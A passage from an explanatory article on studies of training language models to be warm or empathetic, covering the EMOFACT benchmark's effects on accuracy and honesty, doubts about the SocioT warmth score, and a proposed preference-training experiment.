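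Telling a model when to be warm can also fail to make it more empathetic. In a separate experiment with GPT-4o mini, the researchers wrote a prompt that asked for brief acknowledgement of feelings in emotional conversations and no unnecessary warmth elsewhere. The prompt preserved accuracy, but the model's empathy score on counselling questions was 3.35, compared with 3.67 under the prompt that forbade emotional language altogether.

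### Factual questions with an emotional sentence

Shi and colleagues created EMOFACT to separate topic from emotion. It adds a sad, angry, happy or desperate sentence before or after each of 1,664 factual questions, producing 13,312 emotional versions. They tested Llama and DeepSeek before training, after training them to be uniformly warm, and after training them by topic.

The emotional sentences raised honesty on MASK in all six cases, by 0.05 to 0.24, but lowered accuracy in medical reasoning in five of the six. The largest drop was in the original Llama, from 0.43 to 0.29. Almost all of it came from versions with the emotional sentence at the end, where accuracy was 0.17, compared with 0.42 when the sentence was at the start.

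Llama sometimes answered these medical questions by directing the user to crisis support, which counts as an error. Whether that reply is bad depends on the message. One EMOFACT item asks for the average of three typing speeds, then adds, "I feel lost in a dark void, drowning in despair". Few people who received that message from a friend would start with the average. EMOFACT measures whether emotion distracts a model from its task, but an attuned model would sometimes respond to the emotion before doing the task.

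EMOFACT could test attunement if readers also judged the tone of the answers. It already has the necessary crossed design, with each question in an emotionless version and several emotional ones. A model trained by topic should answer a bare arithmetic question plainly and acknowledge the despair in a despairing version of the same question. If it answered both in the same way, it would have learned only to recognise arithmetic.

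### Doubts about scores for warmth

The dispute also extends to how Ibrahim and colleagues measured warmth. They used SocioT Warmth, a score based on GPT-2. It is higher when a text is more likely to follow a phrase like "My friend said" than one like "The stranger said". Language typical of close relationships therefore scores higher, whether or not it suits the message.

Shi and colleagues tested the SocioT score on invented replies. "Just OK." scored 0.187 and "OK." scored 0.153, while a longer reply that called the situation tough, expressed sorrow and offered to listen scored 0.091. In their comparison with human ratings, SocioT scored the short neutral reply higher than the empathetic one in about 88% of cases. When the replies had similar lengths, it did no better than guessing.

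This casts doubt on using the SocioT score to compare models or to decide when to stop training. It doesn't refute the claim that warm training made the models warmer, because Ibrahim and colleagues also collected human ratings. Their warm models wrote shorter replies, so part of the increase in SocioT scores could conceivably reflect length.

Shi and colleagues trained four empathy scorers on about 45,000 rated texts. On pairs of similar length, the best scorer agreed with people 60.7% of the time, barely more than Gemini's 59.7%. Shi and colleagues are unsure whether their scorers detect an appropriate understanding of emotion or only surface warmth. Models given uniformly warm training scored highest in 17 of 18 comparisons with the starting models and the models trained by topic, but a scorer that responded only to surface warmth would give the same result.

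### From supervised training to preferences

All these fine-tuning comparisons applied SFT to assistants that had already been released, so they show what imitating a style can do to a finished model. They don't measure what the original preference stage contributed. Shi and colleagues came closest to preference training, with a single preliminary reinforcement learning run on Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. Another language model rated each reply, mainly on its understanding of the user's state, its warmth and whether it met an unstated need.

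The last of these ratings is closer to a measure of attunement than a general warmth score is. After training, the empathy score for counselling rose from 3.59 to 3.92, while general knowledge fell from 0.35 to 0.29 and honesty from 0.26 to 0.20. There was no comparison run with a reward unrelated to empathy, the kind of control the researchers had asked for in supervised training. Without one, it is unclear whether the empathy reward or reinforcement learning in general caused the losses.

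A preference fine-tuning experiment could use three sets of reply pairs for the same messages. In the first set, the preferred reply is always the warmer one. In the second, it is the reply that better suits the message, which is sometimes the plainer one. In the third, it is chosen at random, to control for the effects of further training. The researchers would train a copy of the same model on each set, then test all three copies on new kinds of situations.

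If the first two copies did equally well with readers, a general preference for warmth would be enough to explain the improvement. If the second gave fewer replies that were too cheerful or too grave, and its ratings fell further when readers saw its replies next to the wrong messages, it would have learned something about situations from the judgements. Both replies in each pair would have to be kind and of similar length, so that the model could not learn to tell them apart by the number of sympathetic words.
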